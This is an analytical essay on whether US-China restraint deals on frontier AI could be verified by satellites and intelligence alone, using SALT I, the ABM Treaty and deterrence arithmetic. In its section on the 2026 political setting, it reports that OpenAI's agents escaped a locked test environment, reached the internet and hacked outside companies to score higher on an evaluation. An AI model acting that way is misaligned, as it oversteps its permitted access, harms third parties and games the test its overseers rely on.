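# Can AI restraint agreements work with partial verification and intelligence?

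## The argument and the background it needs

A restraint deal is an agreement between states to limit, slow or stop some kind of AI development or use. Most deals under discussion in 2026 would start with the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and would restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Neither government trusts the other, so each would want to know whether its rival was complying. Sending inspectors into the rival's data centres and laboratories is the obvious way to check, but states resist this because an inspector who can confirm compliance can also learn secrets.

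Some people argue that an agreement to restrain AI could work without inspectors. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement on missile launchers and the ABM Treaty on missile defences, and each side checked the other's compliance using only satellites and other intelligence systems. If enemies could limit nuclear forces this way, rivals might be able to limit AI too.

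The failure of the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests, which Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, shows the appeal of this approach. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. There were other differences, but that gap mattered, and the talks produced no comprehensive ban. The treaty that followed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive checking.

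### Monitoring, verification, intelligence and inspection

Monitoring means collecting and analysing information about what another state does. Verification means judging from that information whether the state keeps its commitments. Photographing a new building by satellite is monitoring, and deciding whether the building breaks an agreement is verification. Two governments can look at the same photograph and reach different conclusions.

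Verification is partial when the parties expect it to miss some violations. Gleason (2024) points out that under US policy, arms control measures should be "effectively verifiable", but verification need not be perfect or foolproof. The dispute over AI is about how much a state can safely miss.

Intelligence is broader than verification. States gather it on one another with or without an agreement, from satellites, intercepted messages, spies and published documents. Arms controllers use the term national technical means (NTM) for the satellites, radars, listening posts and similar systems of its own that a state uses to check an agreement without entering the other's territory. The term comes from the treaties. Krepon quotes Article XII of the ABM Treaty, which obliged each party to use the national technical means at its disposal to check compliance.

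On-site inspections are checks by foreign or international inspectors inside a state's facilities. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, describes inspection and intelligence as complementary. States see international inspection bodies as legitimate, so inspectors can enter sites, verify what a state has declared, and confirm or disprove an allegation of cheating. National intelligence agencies are more flexible and more likely to detect the first signs of a secret programme. Anyone who argues for doing without inspectors therefore has to explain what else could confirm an agency's suspicions.

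Cooperative measures fall between the two. These are steps a state takes to make itself easier to check, such as declaring its facilities or leaving them visible to satellites. An agreement without inspectors can still include substantial cooperation.

### What there is to observe

To develop frontier AI, companies install thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which need large supplies of power, cooling equipment and fast connections between the chips. During training, the chips adjust a model's internal numbers over a vast body of data until the model performs well. The company then runs the finished model for customers or its own research, often on the same chips. Researchers design the training methods, increasingly with help from AI systems.

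The computing power that all this uses is called compute. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The size of a data centre is easier to grasp in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the AI computing capacity of a single H100, a chip made by the US company Nvidia. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the continuous power draw of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts. A covert cluster is a group of AI chips that one party hides from the others.

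Many proposed deals turn these quantities into rules. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements or for ways of checking them. Four would ban training runs above a set size, with limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A limit at the low end of that range is much harder to check than one at the high end, since a smaller run needs fewer chips, or less time on the same chips.

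Some of what matters leaves much fainter physical traces. Daley notes that the cluster that trains a prohibited model may also serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A data centre's existence is therefore weak evidence of what its owner does there. Better algorithms can get the same result from less compute. Models that reason at length can also gain new abilities from extra compute while they run, with no new training run for an outsider to notice.

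### The six premises

Set out in full, the case for a restraint deal without inspectors has six premises.

1. **A deal needs only enough verification to catch the violations that matter.** A state that cheats a little gains little. The parties can live with missing small breaches if they would notice a significant violation, one large enough to change the balance that the agreement protects.
2. **Treaties checked by satellite met that standard between enemies.** SALT I and the ABM Treaty are the leading cases.
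3. **Frontier AI has large physical inputs visible from outside.** Big data centres need land, power and cooling, and the most advanced chips come from very few suppliers.
4. **Other intelligence covers much of the rest.** Intercepts, informants, financial records and published research can reveal things that the outside of a building does not.
5. **Detection leaves time and means to respond.** The warning time, which runs from the detection of a violation to the point where the violator gains its advantage, has to be long enough for the other side to do something useful.
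6. **Governments and legislatures would accept the remaining doubt.** In the United States a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, and some of them will ask what the satellites might miss.

The conclusion is that rival states could limit at least some kinds of advanced AI with partial verification from outside.

The argument depends on some of these premises more than others. The second is evidence by analogy, so an AI deal could work even if the 1970s treaties were poor models for it, though its supporters would lose their best precedent. The third and fourth can partly replace each other, because a good informant may make up for a poor photograph. Nothing can replace the fifth, because a regime that finds a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied, Daley writes, "provides information, not a warning."

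The argument depends mostly on what counts as "violations that matter". If only an enormous training run could upset the balance between two states, the third premise is easy to satisfy. It is harder to satisfy if a modest run could do so, because monitors would have to find a site that looks like an ordinary commercial building. What counts also changes over time, because algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a dangerous capability, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe. A threshold meant to keep covering that capability therefore has to fall, and the sites that could breach it become smaller and harder to find.

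All six premises also rest on the assumption, which Daley makes explicit, that both sides want restraint. A state that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has little reason to accept monitoring that would erode that lead, and verification cannot create a shared interest where none exists.

### Who comes near this position

Few writers defend the argument in its pure form. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven list on-site inspectors, and six of those seven also list satellite surveillance. The eighth relies on measures such as chip registries, licences, cryptographic proof of what a company trained, and switches that can shut chips down, rather than on inspectors or watching from outside.

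*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) takes the common view. It calls national technical means "a valuable starting point" for finding large AI infrastructure and unusual patterns in energy use, hardware imports and payments. It rates them as weak against software violations and determined concealment, and says inspections should give more robust reassurance, provided that states agree to them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about verification in general. Starting from deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, it concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, and some with existing hardware. This supports the claim that a deal can be checked, which is broader than the claim that outsiders could check it alone.

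Other work supports individual premises. On the fourth, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how agencies might search for covert projects by first identifying the people and organisations likely to run them, much as they once searched for secret weapons programmes. Its methods include human and signals intelligence, and financial records that might show hiring or chip rental. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop unilateral means of monitoring AI compute. It also calls for a fully verifiable data centre and research into cooperative verification technology, so it treats unilateral monitoring as one tool among several.

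Daley comes closest to the argument as a whole. Daley's test case is an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set size in advance and open it to monitoring. The aim is early warning, which is more modest than capping capability. Daley treats how much doubt to tolerate as a political choice that technical evidence can narrow but not settle. Even this scheme has laboratories and cloud providers keep tamper-evident records, and a joint body can request access when the evidence looks bad.

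A related approach would rely on threats instead of a treaty. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors have proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because its rival could respond with cyberattacks or missile strikes on the project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the scheme has trouble with observability. A state can only deter or attack a project it can see, so the third, fourth and fifth premises matter here as much as they do for a deal.

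People who want a formal agreement usually respond to distrust by proposing more access. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both large training runs and dangerous AI research. Verification is a key part of their plan because the parties do not trust each other. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, would place auditors inside the major AI companies. "Plan A", published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on audited sites and on tracking 98.5% of chips (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026), so its verification is partial by design. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 1.5% of which would be about 300,000. Whether a gap of that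 size is tolerable falls under the first premise, with or without inspectors.

Some writers doubt that the nuclear precedent applies to AI at all. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. This is a serious objection to any deal that limits what AI systems can do or how they behave. It is weaker against limits on chips or the size of data centres, because people can count chips and measure data centres.

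### The political setting in late 2026

The question became more pressing on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its model training in response and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development."

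A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier", which the newsletter writer thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that automating AI research could push capabilities beyond human understanding or control, and that competition deters any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

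akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list from July 28, recorded 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees made up 533 of the total and OpenAI employees 330. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the text. A week later, when Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) announced the congressman's support, the number had passed 1,300.

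Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that it played down the danger. The signatories wrote that the world today "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of AI across the frontier, which is awkward for the argument from 1972. Anyone who thinks satellites and spies are enough has to reply that the missing tools are mostly political. Choussat and Khoja make a similar argument for human auditors, who also need no new technology.

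Meanwhile, the two governments had begun to talk about AI again. According to Fudan University, their earlier dialogue dated back to a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, and its first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026, a Chinese spokesperson said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two sides had met by September 24, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

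During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two countries established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text has "AI". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, who warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." That attitude would make it hard to win support in Washington for an international inspectorate, but it is less of an obstacle to national technical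 means, which each state runs for itself.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. This was the closest of the year's agreements to a restraint deal, because it concerns how states may use the technology. Like the dialogue and the incident channel, it set no verified limit. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the commitment would work in practice.

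## How much verification is enough

The argument for a restraint deal without inspectors begins with the claim that a state can tolerate missing some cheating. How much it can tolerate depends on the standard it sets. Complete verification would find every violation. Adequate verification, the American standard during the SALT talks of the 1970s, would find violations large enough to matter in time to protect the other side. Effective verification, which US officials preferred from the 1980s, would detect a militarily significant violation in time to keep the violator from benefiting.

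### What the standards demand

No treaty is "100% verifiable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for members of the US Congress. One reason is that evidence can prove that a state has broken an agreement, but no amount of it can prove that the state has hidden nothing. As the American analyst Amrom Katz put it, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls the remark a tautology. Because it is true by definition, it counts equally against every treaty, and a government that insists on complete verification has in effect decided against arms control.

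The adequacy standard is based on a treaty's purpose. In the summer of 1979, the US Senate was preparing to vote on SALT II, which would have limited each side to 2,250 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. Thomas Milburn, a psychologist at Ohio State University, and Kenneth Watman, a doctoral candidate there, wrote a paper on the treaty's verification for a mock Senate hearing. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), they defined adequate verification as the level at which the chances of timely discovery are "high enough to deter a significant violation". By this standard, the United States had to be able to detect a secret attempt to deploy a strategically significant number of weapons. It also had to notice smaller trends that suggested the Soviets intended to abandon the treaty, early enough to react.

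Milburn and Watman also argued that verification is easier because monitors need to know only about the things the treaty limits, which is much less than military planners would like to know about an enemy. Monitors also do not need proof that would hold up in court, they argued. A government can act on suspicion by asking for an explanation, demanding a correction or threatening to breach the same limit itself, and the other side's reply gives it more evidence.

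They acknowledged that such a system could miss violations, and conservatively assumed that the Soviet Union could secretly deploy 100 extra intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) of an existing type, about 4% of the SALT II ceiling. In testimony that SIPRI quotes, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained that the United States could accept such gaps because of a "double bind". Cheating small enough to stay hidden would not be worth the political risk, and cheating large enough to affect the military balance would be discovered in time. This argument holds only if no violation is both small enough to hide and large enough to matter.

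Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, defended the later standard in a speech to the National Press Club on December 15, 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union had just signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles and allowed on-site inspections. Nitze argued that verification was effective if the United States could be sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way" and, if it had, could "detect such violations in time to respond as necessary". A copy of the speech is in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988).

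Nitze did not promise that inspectors would prevent the Soviet Union from hiding a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of that, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in America. He argued instead that hidden missiles would be of little use, because the Soviet Union could not test them, train crews or maintain bases for them without giving itself away. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that Nitze told senators a month later that a significant secret force would carry "great cost and risk" and become steadily less reliable.

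On paper, Nitze's effective verification looks much like adequate verification. The Congressional Research Service attributes the difference to the Reagan administration's view that even otherwise harmless violations did political damage if Moscow seemed able to break treaties at will, so an effective system should catch some of those too. In practice, according to the same briefing, officials who defended treaties before the Senate used the two standards in much the same way. SIPRI calls the change of word little more than a semantic and symbolic device.

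Milburn and Watman asked whether the chance of discovery was high enough to deter cheating, while Nitze asked whether the United States would find a violation in time and treated deterrence as a welcome result. A system that catches half of all violations might pass Milburn and Watman's test if the other side is cautious, but it fails Nitze's because it misses the other half. SIPRI gives the example of nuclear testing, where a government focused on detection may demand a 90% chance of identifying a secret test, while one focused on deterrence may accept 30%.

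Both definitions also leave someone to decide what is significant, and an amount that looks small as a percentage can be a large number of weapons. One proposal for ending the production of nuclear explosives would have counted verification as adequate if it could detect secret production equal to more than a tenth of the US stockpile over ten years. Each year, 1% of the stockpile could have gone undetected, which SIPRI reckoned was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown thought that any president who defended such a margin would end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

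### When cheating pays

The deterrence test can be put into simple mathematics. Suppose a state is deciding whether to violate an agreement in secret, and count the result of keeping the agreement as zero. If the state cheats and nobody notices, it gains G. If the other side catches it, it loses L, which might include sanctions, a rival's build-up and the collapse of a treaty that it valued. Let p be the chance of getting caught. On average, cheating then pays when

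(1 − p)G > pL

Multiplying out the left side gives G − pG > pL, which is the same as G > p(G + L). So cheating pays as long as p is below G/(G + L), and deterrence requires

p > G/(G + L)

If a violation would bring a gain of 4 when undetected and a loss of 6 when detected, deterrence requires a detection probability p above 4/10, or 0.4. At p = 0.3, the expected gain is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and the expected loss is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so cheating is worthwhile. At p = 0.5, the expected gain is 2 and the expected loss is 3, so even monitoring that misses half of such violations is enough to deter them.

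If the gain is 99 and the loss is 1, deterrence needs p above 0.99. Even a monitoring system that catches nine violations in ten leaves cheating very attractive, with an average gain of 9.9 against an average loss of 0.9. To bring the requirement back down to 0.4, the other side would have to raise the loss from 1 to more than 148.

Partial verification therefore deters less as the prize becomes more decisive. Only the ratio of gain to loss matters, so the 30% and 90% standards for nuclear tests reflect different guesses about that ratio. A 30% chance of detection deters if the loss is more than about 2.3 times the gain, while a 90% chance deters even when the gain is almost nine times the loss. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance is closer to the second worked case than to the first, and no plausible sanction would change that by much. A government that expects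 only a few months' commercial advantage has less to gain, so a lower chance of detection could deter it.

At the other extreme, a state may have nothing to gain from cheating. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of the 2002 Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads, which contained no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, told senators that neither side had an interest in evading the treaty because it recorded reductions both had already announced. When G is zero, any chance of detection is enough, but such a treaty also restrains very little.

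Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, had made a related argument in 1961, before the SALT talks began. He expected the need for inspection to grow as disarmament went on, because each hidden weapon matters more when arsenals are smaller. Ten secret warheads add 0.2% to a force of 5,000 but 20% to a force of 50. SIPRI considers this almost certainly wrong as a general rule. Arsenals grew after 1961, yet demands for verification became stricter, and states that had disarmed together might trust each other more. Those are good reasons to doubt that suspicion stays constant, but a hidden weapon still makes up a larger share of a smaller force. Likewise, if an AI deal closed or capped the largest data centres, a covert cluster that would once have been unremarkable could become one of the most powerful in the world.

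The formula also assumes that a state loses its gain when it gets caught. This is why both definitions insist on detection in time. Suppose that discovery comes late and the violator keeps a share k of the gain. The requirement becomes

p > G/((1 − k)G + L)

If a violator stands to gain 4 and lose 6, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 0.4 to 0.5 if it keeps half the gain after being caught, and to about 0.67 if it keeps all of it. With a gain of 99 and a loss of 1, keeping half the gain pushes the required chance above 1. Even perfect monitoring would not deter that violator unless it gave the other side enough time to take the gain away.

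Nobody can measure G and L, and a government is not a single decision-maker with a fixed estimate of the odds. SIPRI judges game theory "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems because of the simplifications it needs. The formula cannot show that a treaty has enough verification, but it can help identify what an argument about verification has left out, which is usually the size of the gain or the penalty.

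### The odds the cheater believes in

A state's decision to cheat depends on its belief about p, the chance of detection. If a government would gain 4 by cheating undetected and lose 6 if caught, it will cheat when it believes p is 0.3, even if p is actually 0.6. The monitors will probably catch the violation, but they won't have prevented it. A government that wrongly believes monitoring is excellent will comply.

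*Breakout Warning* (Perry, 1977), a secret study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, set out the assumptions behind US arms control policy. The United States assumed that its satellites and other technical systems could show conclusively whether Moscow was complying, and that the Soviet Union could not hide a build-up long enough to threaten the strategic balance. As long as Moscow believed both, the reasoning went, it would not seriously attempt "breakout", meaning a deployment of weapons designed to shift the balance significantly.

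Perry suspected that Soviet officials had underestimated what American satellites could see when they negotiated the first agreements, between 1968 and 1972. Soviet concealment and deception became more widespread afterwards, which Perry took as a sign that the officials had learned more about the satellites' capabilities.

According to SIPRI, Paul Warnke, the chief US negotiator on SALT II, suspected that American monitoring was better than Moscow thought, and that Soviet leaders would be more wary of cheating if they knew more about it. But information that raises a rival's estimate of the chance of detection can also help it hide, which lowers the actual chance. SIPRI accepts that some uncertainty about monitoring helps to deter cheating, but warns that secrecy damages public confidence at home. In an AI deal, each government would have to decide how much to reveal about how it finds data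 centres or chips.

### Four chances to get caught

Milburn and Watman of the Mershon Center argued that even mediocre monitoring adds up, because a weapons programme can be detected at more than one stage. A new strategic weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and they rated the US ability to detect secret work as fair to excellent at every stage except research. As a worst case, they assumed a 0.5 chance that secret work would escape notice at each of the other four stages. They believed a cheat's real odds were much worse.

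To stay hidden, the programme has to escape all four times. The chance of that is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 0.06, which leaves a 0.94 chance of detection. Since a major programme took at least ten years from research to deployment, they considered timely warning extremely likely. Their figures support this. The chance of getting through development, testing and production unseen is 0.125, so seven times in eight the first sighting would come before deployment.

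A 0.94 chance of detection comfortably deters the violator who stands to gain 4 and lose 6, but is too low to deter the one who stands to gain 99 and lose 1. Reaching 0.99 would take seven such stages instead of four, if each one gave the monitors an independent chance of detection.

Multiplying the four numbers is correct only if escaping detection at one stage doesn't change the odds of escaping it at the next, and Perry gave reasons to doubt that. Satellites cannot directly observe much of development, production and training, so the United States might depend on intercepts, defectors or spies for early signs. Good Soviet security could defeat those sources across several stages. A failure of the American satellite system could also let the Soviet Union carry out all the stages without the same chance of detection.

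The figure changes a great deal when the stages are linked. Suppose each stage, taken alone, has a 0.5 chance of escaping notice, but a programme that has escaped once has a 0.8 chance of escaping at each later stage because the same disguise keeps working. The chance of escaping at all four stages is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26. If whatever hides the first stage always hides the rest, the chance is 0.5.

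| How the stages are related | Chance that all four escape | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Later stages escape with chance 0.8 once the first has | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| One disguise hides all four or none | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Escaping detection at one stage can also make it harder to escape at later ones. Milburn and Watman stressed that sensors complement each other, so that infrared or radar images may reveal what camouflage hides from an ordinary camera. Efforts to conceal something can also attract attention. If success at one stage lowered the chance of escaping at each later stage to 0.4, the overall chance of escaping detection would fall to about 0.03. Which effect is stronger depends on the activity, and cannot be determined by multiplying the probabilities for each stage.

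Some violations also skip stages. A state that builds more of an existing missile doesn't need to develop or test a new one. With only production and deployment left, and the same 0.5 chance of detection at each, the programme escapes detection one time in four. Milburn and Watman treated this kind of cheating separately, and their concession of 100 hidden missiles applied to it. The ten-year warning did not apply to every weapon either. Perry estimated that a new ICBM would take four to eight years to develop and deploy, and expected cruise missiles and mobile ICBMs to take less. Any strategic weapon that a state could prepare in secret and then deploy within nine months was a candidate for breakout.

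A covert AI project also has stages, because someone has to obtain the chips, install them, supply power, hire researchers and run the training. These stages involve different people and leave different traces, which gives monitors several chances to detect the project. But a state might install and run the cluster in one disguised building, and the disguise that hides the installation would probably also hide the training. An analyst who treats those two stages as independent chances of detection will overestimate the odds of catching the project.

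### The Heritage critique

By 1987 the adequacy standard had many critics in Washington. Dewey (1987) argued in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, that the United States had relaxed its standards in the 1970s because of several false assumptions. According to Dewey, officials assumed that the mere possibility of detection would deter violations, that the value of the treaties made cheating irrational, and that any secret advantage would be insignificant. They also treated the ability to observe as roughly equal to the ability to catch cheats, and expected the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint US-Soviet body for complaints, to produce satisfactory answers.

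Dewey argued against deterrence by pointing to two violations that had happened anyway. The Soviet Union had developed the SS-25, an ICBM that Washington considered a forbidden new type under SALT II, and had built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in breach of the ABM Treaty. One reply is that a few violations do not show that deterrence failed in general. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* cited General John T. Chain Jr., who testified that the Soviets "have complied with the large majority of the treaties". Those treaties all relied on national technical means and other non-intrusive provisions. His testimony suggests that violations were infrequent, but compliance proves little about deterrence if a state had no wish to cheat.

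A better reply, based on the formula, is that both violations were detected, so the problem was at least partly the penalty. Dewey wrote that Moscow had faced almost no political or military consequences, and that Western trade and lending had continued. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* also complained that the Soviets had kept the gains from their violations without offsetting losses. If so, L was small and k was close to 1. More inspectors would raise p but would not change L or k. The critique is right that the possibility of detection is not enough, but it supports planning a response more strongly than it supports adding inspectors.

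The claim that cheating would be irrational is harder to defend. Milburn and Watman gave it some support by listing what Moscow stood to lose, from trade and technical aid to the treaty itself, and by citing historical studies that found Soviet leaders cautious about risk. But Perry noted that earlier Soviet adventures, including the interventions in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, had seldom brought lasting consequences that Moscow could not accept. Leaders who remembered this could rationally expect a mild penalty. An agreement's value to both sides makes cheating less attractive, but how much less should be established in each case, not assumed in the standard.

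Dewey maintained that the violations often mattered militarily. Gerard Smith, who had led the US team at SALT I, disagreed about the Soviet violations that the Reagan administration alleged. SIPRI records him as saying that they had no "substantial" military significance and did not alter the balance of power. This disagreement reflected a dispute about nuclear strategy. People can tolerate fairly large changes in the balance if they think a secure ability to retaliate is enough, but not if they think a modest lead gives a state political leverage. Critics also held that a rival might use small violations to test whether anyone would object.

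Adequacy can survive this objection, but only if each government agrees internally, before signing, on which violations would be significant. For an AI deal, that means deciding how large a hidden cluster or training run would have to be to count as significant. Otherwise, every ambiguous sighting would reopen the argument about whether small leads matter.

For a deal without inspectors, the most important criticism is that officials confused observing activity with catching violations. Dewey described analysts who had to interpret large amounts of satellite data, often from sketchy evidence, and who hesitated to call anything a violation without proof. The Krasnoyarsk radar went unnoticed for about 18 months because US intelligence was not looking for it there. Dewey also saw that the form of a limit affects how much a sighting proves. A single missile violates a total ban, but if each side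 may keep 33, someone has to work out whether the missile in the photograph is one of the permitted ones.

Milburn and Watman anticipated part of this. Under their rule that suspicion is enough to act on, a blurry image can be useful even when it proves nothing, because it gives the United States grounds to ask questions. Their calculation is more vulnerable because it counts a sighting as a detection. Suppose that monitors have a 0.5 chance of seeing something at each stage, but recognise it as a violation only half the time. The chance of catching the programme at any one stage falls to 0.25, and the chance that it escapes at all four rises to 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, even if the stages are independent. Inspectors could help to resolve such doubts at a site they were allowed to enter, but Dewey conceded that they might not help with a secret factory elsewhere.

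The evidence on consultation is mixed. According to the Mershon Center paper, when the United States questioned Soviet actions that might have violated SALT I, the Soviets either stopped or gave explanations that the United States accepted. Eight years later, Dewey reported that complaints about the most serious violations had produced minimal results. These accounts can both be true, since talks are good for clearing up misunderstandings but much less effective at stopping a state that has decided to cheat. Even a government convinced of a violation may spend years trying to talk the other side back into compliance. According to Gleason, the United States first raised concerns about Russian compliance with the INF Treaty in May 2013, judged Russia in violation in July 2014, and withdrew in August 2019.

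## How satellites verified SALT I and the ABM Treaty

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I Interim Agreement and the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. Their negotiators avoided the need for inspectors by limiting mainly what satellites could see and leaving out some of the most important weapons.

### What the agreements limited

The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Neither side could start building more fixed, land-based launchers for ICBMs after July 1, 1972, although each could finish those already under construction. Each side could add launchers at sea, but beyond a base level it had to retire one older launcher for every new one. The *Interim Agreement* and its protocol set these numbers:

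| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ICBM launchers at signing, including any under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers before replacements | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine missile launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The United States would have had to give up 54 older launchers to reach 710 at sea. The Soviet ICBM total was an American estimate.

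The agreement also barred both sides from converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones, such as the Soviet SS-9. It did not limit bombers, mobile ICBMs or the number of warheads on each missile.

The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, was meant to prevent either side from defending its whole territory against missiles. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) recounts that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress that limits on defences would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. Each side could defend one area around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres and hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles, and their centres had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. In 1974 the two governments agreed to allow only one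 area each.

Interceptors need radars to find and track incoming warheads, so the treaty restricted radars too. According to the letter submitting the agreements to Nixon (Department of State, 1972), a capital's defences could have modern radars in no more than six complexes, each up to three kilometres across. A defended missile field could have two large radars and 18 smaller ones. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, which made them less useful for defending the interior.

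Elsewhere, with a few exceptions, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar (one that steers its beam electronically) with a "potential" above three million. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) define potential as average emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres. A radar that emitted 10,000 watts through a 300-square-metre antenna would be at the limit. Analysts could use photographs to help measure the antenna, but they had to estimate the power in other ways.

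### How the United States watched

American monitoring started with a broad search by CORONA satellites, which first returned pictures in August 1960. They photographed large areas of the Soviet Union and dropped the film to Earth in capsules. CORONA's images revealed buildings, aircraft, submarines and tanks, but few technical details, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, which draws on declassified files of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency in charge of US spy satellites. CORONA's successor, HEXAGON, first flew in June 1971. *HEXAGON Budget Issue* (Berg, 1969) had relayed a forecast that HEXAGON would cover four to eight times as much ground as CORONA, with a best resolution of one foot instead of seven.

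Once a search had located a site, a GAMBIT satellite could photograph it in more detail. GAMBIT covered far less territory, but its pictures were sharp enough to help analysts calculate a missile's range or a bomber's load.

The United States also intercepted signals from Soviet missile tests. During a test, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. American ships, aircraft and ground stations around the edge of the Soviet Union picked up these signals. A more capable listening satellite, RHYOLITE, joined them in June 1970. Analysts could use telemetry to learn how a missile performed in flight, which they could not learn from a photograph of a closed silo.

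Other American satellites detected radars by picking up their transmissions. In November 1970 Electromagnetic Systems Laboratories, an NRO contractor, described how to use the different sources together. It expected photographs to give the first sign of new ABM launch sites, and signals to help identify new radars and new ways of operating old ones. The United States could also track Soviet missiles with its own large radars, and the ABM Treaty exempted radars used for verification from its limit on radar potential.

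Analysts then compared the results. If the Soviet Union had started a forbidden ABM site, a HEXAGON search would probably have shown the construction, and a GAMBIT image might have shown whether the launchers resembled those near Moscow. Once the site's radar began transmitting, its signals would have given analysts separate evidence that the site was for missile defence. Comparing evidence could also show that a building that looked suspicious in one photograph was harmless.

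A CIA memo (1970) reports that between March 1969 and March 1970, American satellites found 215 new Soviet silos in existing ICBM complexes and another 65 in complexes built for shorter-range missiles. CORONA alone found 226 of these 280, about four fifths, though the figures cannot show how many silos the satellites missed. The memo warned that without satellite information, speculation and infighting over the Soviet threat would reduce the intelligence community to "a state of chaos".

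American analysts were confident that they had missed very little. A 1968 intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year, on the grounds that CORONA satellites would have photographed any. That inference is reasonable for ICBM complexes, which are large, slow to build and immobile, but much weaker for something that fits inside an ordinary building.

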